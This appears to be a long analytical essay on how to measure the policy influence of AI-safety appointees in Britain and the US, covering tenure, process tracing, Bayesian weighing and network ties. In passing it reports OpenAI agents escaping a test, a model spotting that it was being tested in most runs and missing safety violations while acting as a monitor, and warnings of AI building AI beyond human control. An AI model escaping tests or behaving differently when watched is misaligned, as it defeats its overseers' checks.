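A patron is the minister or official whose support keeps someone in a role. If the role ends when the patron leaves, it probably depended on that support, although the appointee may simply have wanted to go. If the appointee stays, something else keeps them there, such as influence, useful skill, employment protection or low visibility.

To check whether employment protection kept an appointee in the job, an observer can look at colleagues on the same kind of contract. If nearly all of them stayed too, the contract is enough to explain it. If the new minister never made a decision about the appointee, perhaps because nobody mentioned the job in the first briefings, the appointee probably stayed because of low visibility. Useful skill would explain why a new minister with different aims gives the appointee new technical work. To show influence, the observer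 needs evidence that the new minister kept or adopted something because of the appointee, and would not have done so with the likely replacement in the job.

Influence can also shorten a career. A new government is more likely to replace an adviser who shaped the old government's best-known policy than a specialist who changed nothing. If the policy stays in place after the adviser leaves, that can therefore be better evidence of influence than if the adviser had kept the job.

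### Jade Leung under three prime ministers

Leung became chief technology officer of Britain's institute in 2023, when Sunak was Prime Minister, according to *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025). She kept the job when Labour won the July 2024 general election. In August 2025 Starmer made her his AI adviser as well. She reported directly to him and to the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, and split her time between Downing Street and the institute.

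Kyle moved on within weeks, and Starmer left office in July 2026. Leung stayed on and advised Burnham for about ten weeks. If she was a special adviser, her contract would have ended when Starmer left, and Burnham would have had to give her a new one. If she was an ordinary civil servant, she could have stayed without any decision by Burnham. The government has not published the legal basis of the appointment, so those ten weeks may show Burnham's confidence in her or only that nobody had changed the arrangement.

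Leung left both full-time jobs in September 2026 and took up new advisory roles and a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The Cabinet Office attributed the move to "personal circumstances". The government promised to appoint another adviser.

Governments sometimes describe a dismissal as a personal decision, so a coder should record the reason as stated. The personal reasons given for Leung's move are plausible. A prime minister who only wanted a different adviser would not have needed to take away her job at the institute too, or to give her two new roles. Burnham was also still looking for a successor in late October, which would be odd if he had moved her to make room for someone. Leung is best recorded as having stayed in government with a smaller role, for stated personal reasons.

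Employment protection and technical skill are enough to explain why she remained chief technology officer in 2024. Her promotion in 2025 is more informative, because Starmer had to choose her, and she had joined the institute under his opponents. The promotion gave her a direct line to him, which is good evidence of access, but her length of service cannot show whether she changed any of his decisions.

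### Henry de Zoete's return

De Zoete was the Prime Minister's adviser on AI from 2023 to 2024 and led the work that set up the institute, according to his government profile, *Henry De Zoete*. The Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* dates the end of the job to July 2024, the month Sunak lost power.

Trendall (2026) points out in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* that de Zoete's job as an adviser was a civil service post. It therefore did not have to end when Sunak left office. But de Zoete had close links to the Conservatives. He had been a special adviser to the Conservative minister Michael Gove and digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. His departure is consistent with a role that depended on a patron, whether Labour declined to keep him or he did not want to stay.

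A study that ended in 2024 would have recorded de Zoete as having left. Over the next year he sat on a health department working group on data and technology. In March 2026 Starmer's government hired him part-time as an adviser on AI and investment. When Trendall asked whether the department had advertised the job or considered anyone else, it said only that it had followed the recruitment rules.

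De Zoete became director of the institute in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). He replaced the interim director, Adam Beaumont, who returned to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

The AI Security Institute had started looking for a permanent director in June, before Burnham took office. Its advertisement, *Director AISI*, offered £100,000 to £162,500 a year and invited applications under the civil service's rules on fair and open competition. If de Zoete won the post that way, the recruitment began under one prime minister and finished under another, and perhaps neither chose him personally.

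Returning under a rival party is stronger evidence that someone's skills were wanted than staying in post. Employment protection cannot explain why a Labour government hired de Zoete after he had left, and he was too well known in Westminster for low visibility to explain it, so someone decided that he was useful. His relevant skills were probably political and managerial, because the director leads on policy, national security and operations, while a chief research officer of equal rank leads on the science.

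By then, the institute that de Zoete helped set up had lasted two years beyond his first job. If Sunak would not have created it with another adviser, de Zoete's influence continued while he held no AI post in government, and counting only his months in office would miss that.

### Colleagues who also stayed

Two less prominent officials also stayed on through the same changes. Ollie Ilott, who now leads the AI Taskforce, was the institute's founding director and became interim director general for AI in August 2025. His official profile, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, lists earlier work on Brexit and Covid and in the Prime Minister's private office. Nate Burnikell was head of safety in the 2023 taskforce and became the institute's chief strategy officer in 2026. His earlier jobs, listed in *Nate Burnikell*, included work on supply chains and on housing for Ukrainian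 refugees.

Both were generalists who moved into AI from other urgent government projects, and both rose under three prime ministers. Staying was evidently common at the institute, so it is weak evidence about any one person.

Keeping a role after a change of government can be weak evidence of influence, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an observer thinks that one in five senior appointees at an institute has influence. When the government changes, 90% of those with influence keep a role, and so do 80% of those without it. Among 100 appointees, 18 with influence and 64 without it would stay. The chance that someone who stayed has influence is then 18 ÷ 82, or about 22%, barely higher than the original 20%.

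Leaving would change the estimate more. Two appointees with influence and 16 without it would leave, so the chance that someone who left had influence falls to 2 ÷ 18, or about 11%. If influential people were more likely than others to lose their jobs, as they might be under a hostile new minister, leaving would raise that chance instead.

### A new prime minister from the same party

Burnham and Starmer both belong to Labour. A change of leader within a party should normally be a weaker test than a change of party, because the new leader has the same MPs, inherits the same election promises and keeps many of the same ministers. Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* reported that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister since September 2025, kept the brief under Burnham and gained the right to attend cabinet.

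Yet the change of prime minister in 2026 disrupted the government's work on technology more than the change of party in 2024 had. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology survived Labour's victory over the Conservatives, but Burnham abolished it on his first day. He also scrapped Starmer's plan for digital identity cards, according to *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026). Burnham had publicly opposed making the cards compulsory, and Starmer had already dropped that requirement.

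The test requires a new principal who disagrees with the old one on the subject in question, and party is therefore a rough guide to that. Burnham disagreed with Starmer on digital identity, but there is no comparable sign that they disagreed on testing advanced AI, and Burnham moved the institute closer to his own office. The institute survived the closure of its parent department, but that does not show that its leaders won over a sceptic.

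The change of government in July 2026 was a fair test of Leung's place in Downing Street, because Burnham could have wanted his own adviser. But it was a weak test of support for her work at the institute, because the same minister stayed in charge there.

Researchers also have to decide how long to wait before they count someone as gone. Patrick Vallance, Starmer's science minister, left the government in July, according to Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’*. Within days Burnham made him chair of the new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). A count taken on the day of the reshuffle would have missed his return. Recording each person's position six and twelve months after the change would avoid this.

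### The American institute after Biden

Donald Trump's return in January 2025 was a harder test than either British change, because he belonged to the other party and had promised to undo his predecessor's approach. When Howard Lutnick renamed the institute that June, he said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025, about a year after her appointment and a few weeks after Trump took office. She had previously advised President Biden on economic policy at the White House. The timing and her background suggest that the role depended on the Biden administration. Her departure doesn't show that she lacked influence, since an official close to one president would expect to leave under the next, whatever she had achieved.

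Paul Christiano, whom the same administration appointed, was still head of AI safety in mid-2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Transformer is an AI news site funded mainly by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), so it is not a neutral judge of the centre's merits. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that testing and research had continued much as they had under Biden.

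The centre kept its staff and mission through a change of party, but Transformer judged that the administration had "sidelined" it. When the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models in 2026, the centre had only a peripheral role in the decision. Its survival under a critical president is more consistent with useful skills or low visibility than with influence.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill the House science committee considered in June 2026, would write the centre's role into law. A later president who disliked the centre might then keep it only because abolishing it would require another act of Congress, so its survival could be less informative.

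### Two accounts of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to direct the centre. He was out within days, although the government had not changed. Two accounts of what happened lead to different entries for his time in office.

In the dismissal account, Burns had started work. Hansen's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* relays a Washington Post report that he was asked to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the administration over military use of its models. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick that Burns had lasted four days.

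According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Burns never took over, and the department selected Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the onboarding formalities. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

| What to record | Dismissal account | Onboarding account |
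|---|---|---|
| Whether Burns held the post | Yes, for four days | No |
| How it ended | He resigned on request | The department changed its choice |
| Reason | His work for Anthropic | None stated |
| Average time in office of the centre's past directors | About 5 months | About 7.5 months |

In the averages, Kelly's tenure is 12 months and Fall's is three. One disputed case changes the result by half because there are so few directors.

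More outlets support the dismissal account, but several rely on the Post. Khanna cites the Post too, so his letter adds little independent evidence. The Commerce official had an interest in making the episode sound routine. According to a note under Mitchell's article, an earlier version said Burns "would leave CAISI", which suggests Burns had already started there.

The accounts may also describe the same few days. New employees often do paperwork after their first day, and the department could have chosen Fall while Burns was doing his. The onboarding account also doesn't rule out Anthropic as the reason. The form federal agencies use to record each hire and departure would show whether Burns had formally started. Until it is public, a coder should enter the date of selection, mark the start date as disputed, and calculate any average both ways.

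Burns had too little time to influence the centre's work under either account, but the dismissal account does bear on who controlled the post. His LinkedIn profile listed Anthropic as his employer, so Commerce could hardly have missed the connection. If the White House then objected, it overruled the department's choice, and a director needed support from both.

### Chris Fall and Arvind Raman

Fall took over in late April. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then worked at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that he was resigning.

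A department official told Axios' *Scoop* that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. The department had not mentioned this in April, when it announced him as the "next Director". Khanna cited reports that the White House had forced Fall out, but in the same letter wrote that he had resigned. It is best to record the reason for his departure as unknown and include all three versions.

Fall had served Trump before and had no reported connection to Anthropic, yet he lasted only about three months. Burns might also have been gone by the autumn if he had kept the job in April. Burns's link to Anthropic may explain why he left within days, but something about the post, or about the administration's plans for it, seems to have made it insecure for anyone.

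Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, took office as head of NIST on 30 June and became the centre's acting director when Fall left. He held the acting role because he headed NIST, so his staying on is little evidence of whether the administration wanted his views on AI. A list of AI appointments should mark him as acting, or it will appear to show that the centre had found a new leader.

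In July the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. By 8 November it had not named one, according to ABC News, though the post still existed. Some of the centre's work also continued. In July the centre and its British counterpart released a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, so the centre had not yet stopped publishing entirely that month.

### How long appointees normally stay

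American appointees who need Senate confirmation typically stay in a post for two to three years, and most leave when the other party wins the White House. Kelly's departure was therefore unremarkable. Fall's was very early by that standard, though the comparison is imperfect because the centre's director does not need Senate confirmation.

Career managers tend to stay longer than political appointees. In *The Politics of Presidential Appointments* (2008), the political scientist David Lewis compared the George W. Bush administration's grades for federal programmes. Programmes run by political appointees scored lower on average than those run by career managers, and Lewis attributed part of the gap to the career managers' longer service and greater experience in their agencies. The right comparison for a specialist like Christiano is other technical staff, for whom two years in the same agency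 is not unusual.

Turnover was also high among Trump's other officials working on AI. David Sacks, who joined the administration as its AI czar, had given up that role by mid-2026. When people on several sides of the AI safety debate leave within 18 months, one departure is weak evidence that any side has lost.

The best comparison for Leung's 13 months as the British adviser is with the job's previous holders. De Zoete served at most 19 months, and Clifford served under Starmer for about a year at most. Leung's tenure was therefore normal, which is another reason to doubt that Burnham pushed her out.

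De Zoete's time as director cannot yet be compared with anyone's. The advertisement for the post set an expected minimum of three years, which binds neither side, and by early December 2026 he had served less than four months. A coder should enter "at least three months, still in post", because recording a completed term would make his tenure look like Fall's.

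## Tracing an appointee's work into policy

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham read MPs parts of the letter from UK AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, and announced new AI policy the same afternoon. The letter is a traceable output, meaning an appointee's document, test or proposal that a researcher can follow through the record into an official decision. Tracing it takes some care, because a prime minister can quote a letter to support a decision he has already made.

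### Three ways to measure influence on a decision

Researchers can ask the people involved who changed the decision. Interviews are quick and may uncover conversations that left no record, but participants see only part of what happened and often have reasons to credit themselves or their allies. After Burnham's announcement, Liam Byrne pointed to his own committee's report. Burnham credited the institute, AI companies and other leaders, but even he may not know what he would have announced without the letter.

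Researchers can also compare the outcome with what each person said they wanted. This needs only published positions and policies, so it works for hundreds of decisions at once. Its weakness is the selection problem, because the minister may have appointed someone who already shared the minister's view.

Process tracing follows a single decision step by step through dated drafts, emails, minutes and interviews. At each step, the researcher works out what the records should show under each competing explanation, then checks them. If an adviser claims to have changed a bill, for example, the researcher looks for the advice and the drafts from before and after it. The method depends on records that governments may keep private for decades, and a finding about one bill reveals little about the next. A researcher may also stop at the adviser's memo and miss that the adviser copied the idea from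 a campaign group. Dür reviews all three methods in his work on lobbying and recommends combining them.

### Four tests for a piece of evidence

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera described four tests for the evidence used in process tracing. They differ in how likely the evidence is if an explanation is true and how likely it is if the explanation is false. In the fictional case of Ames, an adviser who argued for compulsory AI tests before the minister agreed to them, all four can be applied to the claim that Ames changed the minister's mind.

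A straw in the wind is weak evidence whether or not the researcher finds it. Three meetings between Ames and the minister in the month before the decision are slightly more likely if Ames was persuading the minister, but advisers meet ministers about many things. Finding no meetings would also be weak evidence, because Ames could have done the persuading in a memo.

A hoop test is one an explanation must pass to survive. For Ames's argument to explain the minister's decision, Ames must have made it before the minister decided. If the minister signed the order on 3 March and Ames first raised the subject on 10 March, the explanation fails. If Ames raised it in February, the explanation survives, but so does the same explanation for anyone else who raised it in February.

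Smoking-gun evidence strongly supports an explanation, but its absence does little to weaken that explanation. An example would be a note in which the minister wrote, "I opposed this until I read Ames's paper." Ministers seldom write such notes, even when a paper has changed their minds.

A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates its rivals. For example, a department might log everything the minister reads before a decision and require the minister to record the reason for it. If Ames's paper is the only new entry and its main argument is the recorded reason, Ames changed the minister's mind. A log whose only new entry is a police report on a cyber-attack would rule that out. Few governments keep records complete enough for this test.

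Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, puts the four tests on one scale. It uses odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. After finding a piece of evidence, a researcher multiplies the odds by the chance of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. All the numbers below are invented.

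| Test | Chance of the evidence if Ames changed the minister's mind | Chance if Ames did not | If found, multiply the odds by | If missing, multiply the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Smoking gun | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.81 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | 0.05 |

Failing the hoop test cuts the odds to a tenth, while passing it less than doubles them. Passing the smoking-gun test raises the odds a lot, while failing it lowers them only a little. Neither test addresses the possibility that the runner-up for Ames's job would have written an equally persuasive paper.

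### The letter of 29 November

De Zoete and Burnikell warned in their four-page letter that companies were using AI to build their next models. They also raised the possibility that AI could build more capable AI "without any human involvement", which researchers call recursive self-improvement, but said it was highly uncertain how far this would go.

The fullest press account is *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), from a small technology site. It reports that the directors told Burnham there were "no known methods" for making a model consistently behave as its developers intend. They also gave him figures from leading AI companies. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

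Other figures came from the institute's own testing. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, but by February the doubling time had fallen to under five months. The strongest models released since then were improving faster still. Faisal adds that when the institute evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed and suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs.

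On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who chair other committees and question the Prime Minister. Byrne's transcript shows that Burnham read out the warning about companies using AI to build AI, and the directors' conclusion that AI could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control" it and that serious harm might follow. He also read out their caveat that they "remain highly uncertain".

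*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, attributes to the letter the statement that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The transcript shows that these are Burnham's own words, between the two quotations. A researcher who relied on the newspaper would record him as repeating the directors when he was adding to what they had written.

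### What Burnham announced

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails" that Burnham wants other countries to accept. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI must serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

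Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" built on these guardrails. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December.

The table compares the announcement with the passages of the letter that Burnham and the press quoted, and with earlier public sources.

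| What Burnham announced | Match in the quoted passages | Earlier public source |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that AI could soon build itself | Close | Company statements |
| Human control and the ability to intervene | Partial: the directors warned that oversight could fall behind | The Byrne committee's report |
| Openness and rapid incident reports | None | The Byrne committee's report |
| Independent checks on developers | None | The Byrne committee's report |
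| AI for the public good | None | The Byrne committee's report, in general terms |
| An agreement through the G20 | None | Burnham's speech to the United Nations in September |
| A cabinet committee on AI | None | None among these sources |

The letter therefore matches Burnham's diagnosis much better than it matches his proposed remedies. Even his diagnosis differs from the letter's. The directors wrote of AI building AI without human involvement, whereas Burnham's office wrote of "systems that could build themselves without human control". The second description is more alarming, because a company might leave all the research to AI and still be able to switch it off. Burnham also said that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", without the directors' caveat.

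A less obvious match is with the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, an explainer published on the same day. The primer describes a stage at which AI might develop its successors with "little or no human" involvement, and Burnham's office used the same four words. Someone at the institute may have supplied the wording, but the phrase is common enough that the match is only weak evidence of this.

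### Did the government ask for the letter?

Burnham's office asked the institute to publish the letter. That is not evidence that the office asked the directors to write it, but the timing suggests that the letter was part of a plan. Burnham told MPs that the letter had arrived on Sunday. By 3.14 on Monday afternoon, his office had published an announcement with a named international agreement, a new cabinet committee and a task for the institute. It published the letter ten minutes later. Officials could have prepared all this overnight, but they more likely started before the letter arrived.

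Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, before the date on the letter. He told MPs that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking. The institute's explainer also suggests preparation, because its staff are unlikely to have written and checked it on a Sunday. That evening Burnham's office published a second document, the two-page *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026), in his name.

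The claim that the letter prompted the announcement therefore probably fails a hoop test, because the cause has to come before the decision. The claim that the directors prompted it may still pass. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham's view that AI development could soon need few people came from conversations "over recent days" with company leaders and the institute. If the directors persuaded him then, and he afterwards asked them to put their case in writing, his request would be a result of their influence. If he had already decided and wanted an official document to show MPs, the letter would be closer to expertise supply.

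### Did the ideas come from Byrne's committee?

Byrne is right that his committee's report of 18 November resembles what Burnham announced. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had listed ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of independent checks on safety claims and of compulsory incident reports. It had also asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety during its G20 presidency.

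The committee wanted Parliament to create legal powers to inspect models and stop their release, but Burnham's four principles contain no such powers. If he took his principles straight from the report, he or his officials left out its most demanding proposals. Burnham and the committee may instead have both drawn on ideas that were already common among people working on AI policy.

The committee's report and the letter are not independent of each other. UK AISI gave evidence to the committee on 13 October, on a panel with senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). If the institute's representatives argued for independent checks that day, the committee could have taken the idea from them and passed it on to Burnham. Byrne's claim and a claim on behalf of the institute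 could then both be true.

Burnham told MPs that independent experts could be "embedded within the AI labs", a detail that his office left out of its announcement but that might help to trace the source. Almost everyone who writes about AI policy favours transparency, so finding that word in an earlier document proves little. A memo that proposed placing experts inside the companies and reached Burnham before he adopted the idea would be much better evidence.

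### Would Burnham have acted anyway?

Several events had given Burnham good reason to act. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. In the week before the Liaison Committee met, an attack that Burnham believed AI had assisted forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. He also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

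The warning about AI building AI was also public well before the letter. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had stated that recursive self-improvement was not inevitable, but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, contains the same 26% figure from Anthropic that the directors gave Burnham, and urges heads of government to prepare. On 6 November, Cotra (2026) discussed an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, and concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

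Burnham could have got the warning from any of these, or directly from the companies. He told MPs that some people in the AI companies had said that "intervention is needed".

His plan for the G20 was older still. In September he told the United Nations that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" for advanced AI, as Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported, so a letter written in late November cannot have caused it. The directors might have influenced the speech, since de Zoete had arrived in August, but evidence of that would have to come from the weeks before the speech.

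The government had left more of the detail open, since Narayan had not ruled out any intervention when he wrote to Byrne that month. The directors are therefore more likely to have changed the content of the principles in the autumn, or how urgently Burnham presented them, than the decision to seek an international agreement.

### Weighing the evidence with Bayes' rule

To use Bayes' rule, a researcher first has to make the claim specific. Suppose the claim is that Burnham would not have announced the four principles on 30 November if other people had been directing the institute. Before looking at the evidence, the researcher gives this a probability of 20%, or odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Every probability in the table is invented to show the method.

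| Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Multiply the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnham quoted the letter | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Burnham credited the institute | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| He had promised to seek G20 principles in September | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Byrne's committee had already published similar proposals | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A prime minister who has already decided to act will want an expert warning to quote, so he or she would be fairly likely to quote the letter even if the claim were false. The new odds are 0.25 × 1.6 × 1.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 0.15 ÷ 1.15, or about 13%. On these numbers, the letter's prominence does not outweigh the earlier sources.

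A researcher who started at 50% would end at about 38%. The evidence lowers both researchers' estimates but leaves them far apart.

Multiplying the numbers like this is valid only if each piece of evidence adds something new. Quoting the letter and crediting the institute may both reflect one decision by Burnham's office to feature the institute prominently in the announcement. If he was certain to credit the institute once he had quoted its directors, the credit should not change the odds, and the result falls to about 9%.

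Better records could change the probability much more. Suppose a mid-November draft of Burnham's statement contained no principles, and the next draft contained all four with a note that de Zoete had proposed them. If this evidence were 20 times as likely with the claim true as with it false, the odds would rise from 0.15 to 3, and the probability to 75%. Suppose instead that an email showed Burnham's staff asking for a letter to accompany principles they had already written. If this evidence were 0.4 times as likely with the claim true as with it false, the probability would fall to about 6%.

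### Being quoted, being followed and changing the outcome

De Zoete and Burnikell were certainly quoted, which is good evidence of access.

The directors were followed if the government did what they recommended. Burnham accepted their assessment that oversight might fall behind, but a minister could accept that and still reject any new safeguards. If the directors had privately recommended the four principles, Burnham followed their advice. He quoted them without following it if they had recommended a law and got an international discussion instead.

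Showing that an appointee changed the outcome is harder still, because it depends on what someone else in the post would have written. Much of the letter rested on company figures and on tests by the institute's staff, which another director would also have had. Another director might have judged the evidence too uncertain for a warning to the Prime Minister, or might have sent it in September. It would help to compare the letter with the advice that Adam Beaumont, the interim director until August, gave ministers about the same risks. If he had already given a similar warning and nobody acted on it, either the new directors were more persuasive or events had made ministers more willing to listen.

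The directors could also have changed the outcome without being quoted. If they had talked Burnham out of announcing a weaker set of principles, neither the letter nor the transcript would show it.

### Secrecy and missing outputs

Most of what appointees write for ministers never becomes public. The AI Security Institute acknowledges in its research agenda that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive. Some documents appear only in part. Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence, and Cotra wrote about METR's findings without seeing the unredacted report.

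In a secretive organisation, finding no public trace of an appointee's influence is only weak evidence that they had none, as Bayes' rule shows. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of influential appointees leave a public trace of their influence, and 20% of the others leave something that looks like one. Finding no trace multiplies the odds that an appointee is influential by 0.7 ÷ 0.8, or 0.875, so a probability of 20% falls only to about 18%. If the organisation published nearly everything, and 90% of influential appointees left a trace, finding none would lower the probability from 20% to about 3%.

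An organisation's outputs can also stop for reasons unrelated to its staff's influence, as when CAISI stopped publishing its research in 2026.

Governments choose what to release, and this distorts the record in the other direction. Burnham had the directors' letter published because it supported what he was about to announce. If the directors had written that new safeguards were unnecessary, he would have had little reason to read their letter to MPs. A researcher who studies only published advice will therefore overestimate how often ministers follow advice.

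### Who wrote the letter?

De Zoete and Burnikell signed the letter, which shows that they took responsibility for it but not that they came up with its contents. Analysts may have drafted the warning, and other staff ran the cyber tests behind its figures. The institute's explainer has no named author. If a researcher known for work on AI risk had written the letter's most important sentence, readers of the public record would still credit it to de Zoete and Burnikell.

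Joint work also makes individual influence hard to measure, even with better records. Suppose the letter did change Burnham's mind, and either director would have sent the same letter without the other. Replacing only de Zoete or only Burnikell would have changed nothing, so each had zero individual influence. Their individual influences therefore add up to zero, even though replacing both would have changed the policy.

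Drafts with names and dates could show who introduced a particular warning and whether colleagues objected. Without such drafts, a coder can credit the letter to the institute's leadership but should record each director's influence as unknown.

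## Coding ties to AI risk networks

Even a well-documented policy change counts as influence by the AI risk network only if the appointee who caused it had some connection to the network. Researchers check for ties, which are recorded links such as a job, a grant or a co-authored paper. Most public biographies contain several, but ties are easier to find than to interpret, because the same job can reflect someone's beliefs, loyalties or abilities.

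### Six kinds of tie

In the table below, "belief" means thinking that advanced AI could cause severe or catastrophic harm. "Loyalty" means being willing to favour the network's people or organisations even when that does not serve the government.

| Tie | Evidence of belief | Evidence of loyalty | Evidence of skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | Strong, at the date of the statement | Some | None |
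| Employment | Fair at a non-profit with a stated cause, weak at a company | Fair while the job lasts | Fair to strong, depending on the job |
| Funding | Fair if the funder selects for belief | Fair if the money is renewable | Fair if the competition was hard |
| Co-authorship | Weak | Weak | Strong on the paper's subject |
| Signed statement | Strong, but only for the exact words | Weak | None |
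| Event attendance | Weak | Weak | Weak |

A signature often shows little more than that someone accepted a text. In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, led a statement about the company's risk-taking. More than 1,000 people have signed it, including Nobel laureates and winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Many of the signatories may never have met anyone who works at the Center.

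A single co-authored paper can produce many ties. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, presents a method for drawing out a language model's abilities without human-labelled answers. It has 13 authors from Anthropic, two universities and several other organisations. A coder who counts every pair of co-authors as tied would record 78 ties (13 × 12 ÷ 2), though some of the pairs may barely have spoken.

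Borgatti and Halgin (2011), in *On Network Theory*, distinguish lasting ties, such as friendships and reporting lines, from events, such as emails and phone calls. Researchers can measure how long a lasting tie continues and count how often events occur. A job at a non-profit is a lasting tie, while a conference talk is an event. Borgatti and Halgin add that researchers often use shared club membership as a proxy for relationships they cannot observe. People can become friends by joining a club, but friends also join clubs together. Similarly, someone may join an AI risk organisation because they are worried about AI, or become worried after working there.

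Weak ties can still help someone get a post. The sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose work Borgatti and Halgin discuss, argued that people often hear about jobs through acquaintances rather than close friends. A brief meeting at a conference may be how an appointee learned of the vacancy, even though it is poor evidence of what they believe.

### Who decides where the network ends

Laumann, Marsden and Prensky (1983) called the choice of whom to include in a network the boundary specification problem. In what they called the realist view, members themselves recognize the network, and the researcher must find out whom they regard as belonging. In the nominalist view, the researcher draws the boundary to suit the research question.

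Borgatti and Halgin take the nominalist view that the researcher's question defines the network. Asking people in the same office "Who are your friends?" and "Whom do you ask for advice?" produces different networks, and neither is the true one. They blame part of the difficulty on confusing networks with groups. Unlike a network, a group has a natural boundary between insiders and outsiders, even if some cases are unclear, so a researcher studying gangs in Los Angeles should not count every young man in the area as a member.

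The AI risk network has no membership list, and nobody can expel anyone from it, so a coder has to decide who counts as part of it and justify that choice. Effective altruism is closer to a group, because people say they belong to it or have left.

Laumann and colleagues describe three ways to choose whom to include in a network. In a study of AI risk, a researcher could include everyone who has worked at certain organisations, everyone who took part in certain events, or everyone linked to a few well-known people. Following links from person to person soon brings in far too many people. If each person added 20 new professional contacts, the first step would add 20 people, the second 400 and the third 8,000. Real contacts overlap a good deal, but three steps could still cover most of a small field.

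Press reports sometimes rely on chains this long. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) links Anthropic to Jason Matheny, a White House technology adviser from 2021 to 2022, and to staff he hired. The chain runs from the officials to a non-profit, then to a funder of the non-profit, then to Anthropic, in which the funder had invested. This could be relevant to conflicts of interest, but it is very weak evidence of what any of the officials thought about AI.

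Small, Perry and colleagues (2021), in *The Boundary Specification Problem in Network Analysis*, credit Laumann and colleagues with arguing that network data are valid only if the boundary fits the social system under study. A researcher who wants to know whether donors paid for access should trace grants and salaries. If the question is whether people who fear an AI catastrophe changed policy, the researcher should look at what appointees have said about that risk, and include appointees with no tie to any organisation.

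People who worry about AI also disagree about the boundary. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruists have become too entangled with the companies building AI and too willing to let AI take charge of humanity's future. Williams wants "humanists" to lead instead. A single code for "tied to the AI risk network" could put Williams, the Center for AI Safety and a safety researcher at Anthropic in the same category, although they disagree about whether Anthropic is making things better. Coders can avoid hiding that disagreement by recording ties to named organisations first and combining them later.

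### Paul Christiano's appointment in 2024

The dispute over Christiano began before his appointment was official. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that staff and scientists at NIST had threatened to resign if he got the job. They reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism, a view that prioritizes humanity's long-term future, could compromise the institute's objectivity. One source alleged that officials had rushed him through the hiring process. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo reportedly made the choice herself, although the post was not political.

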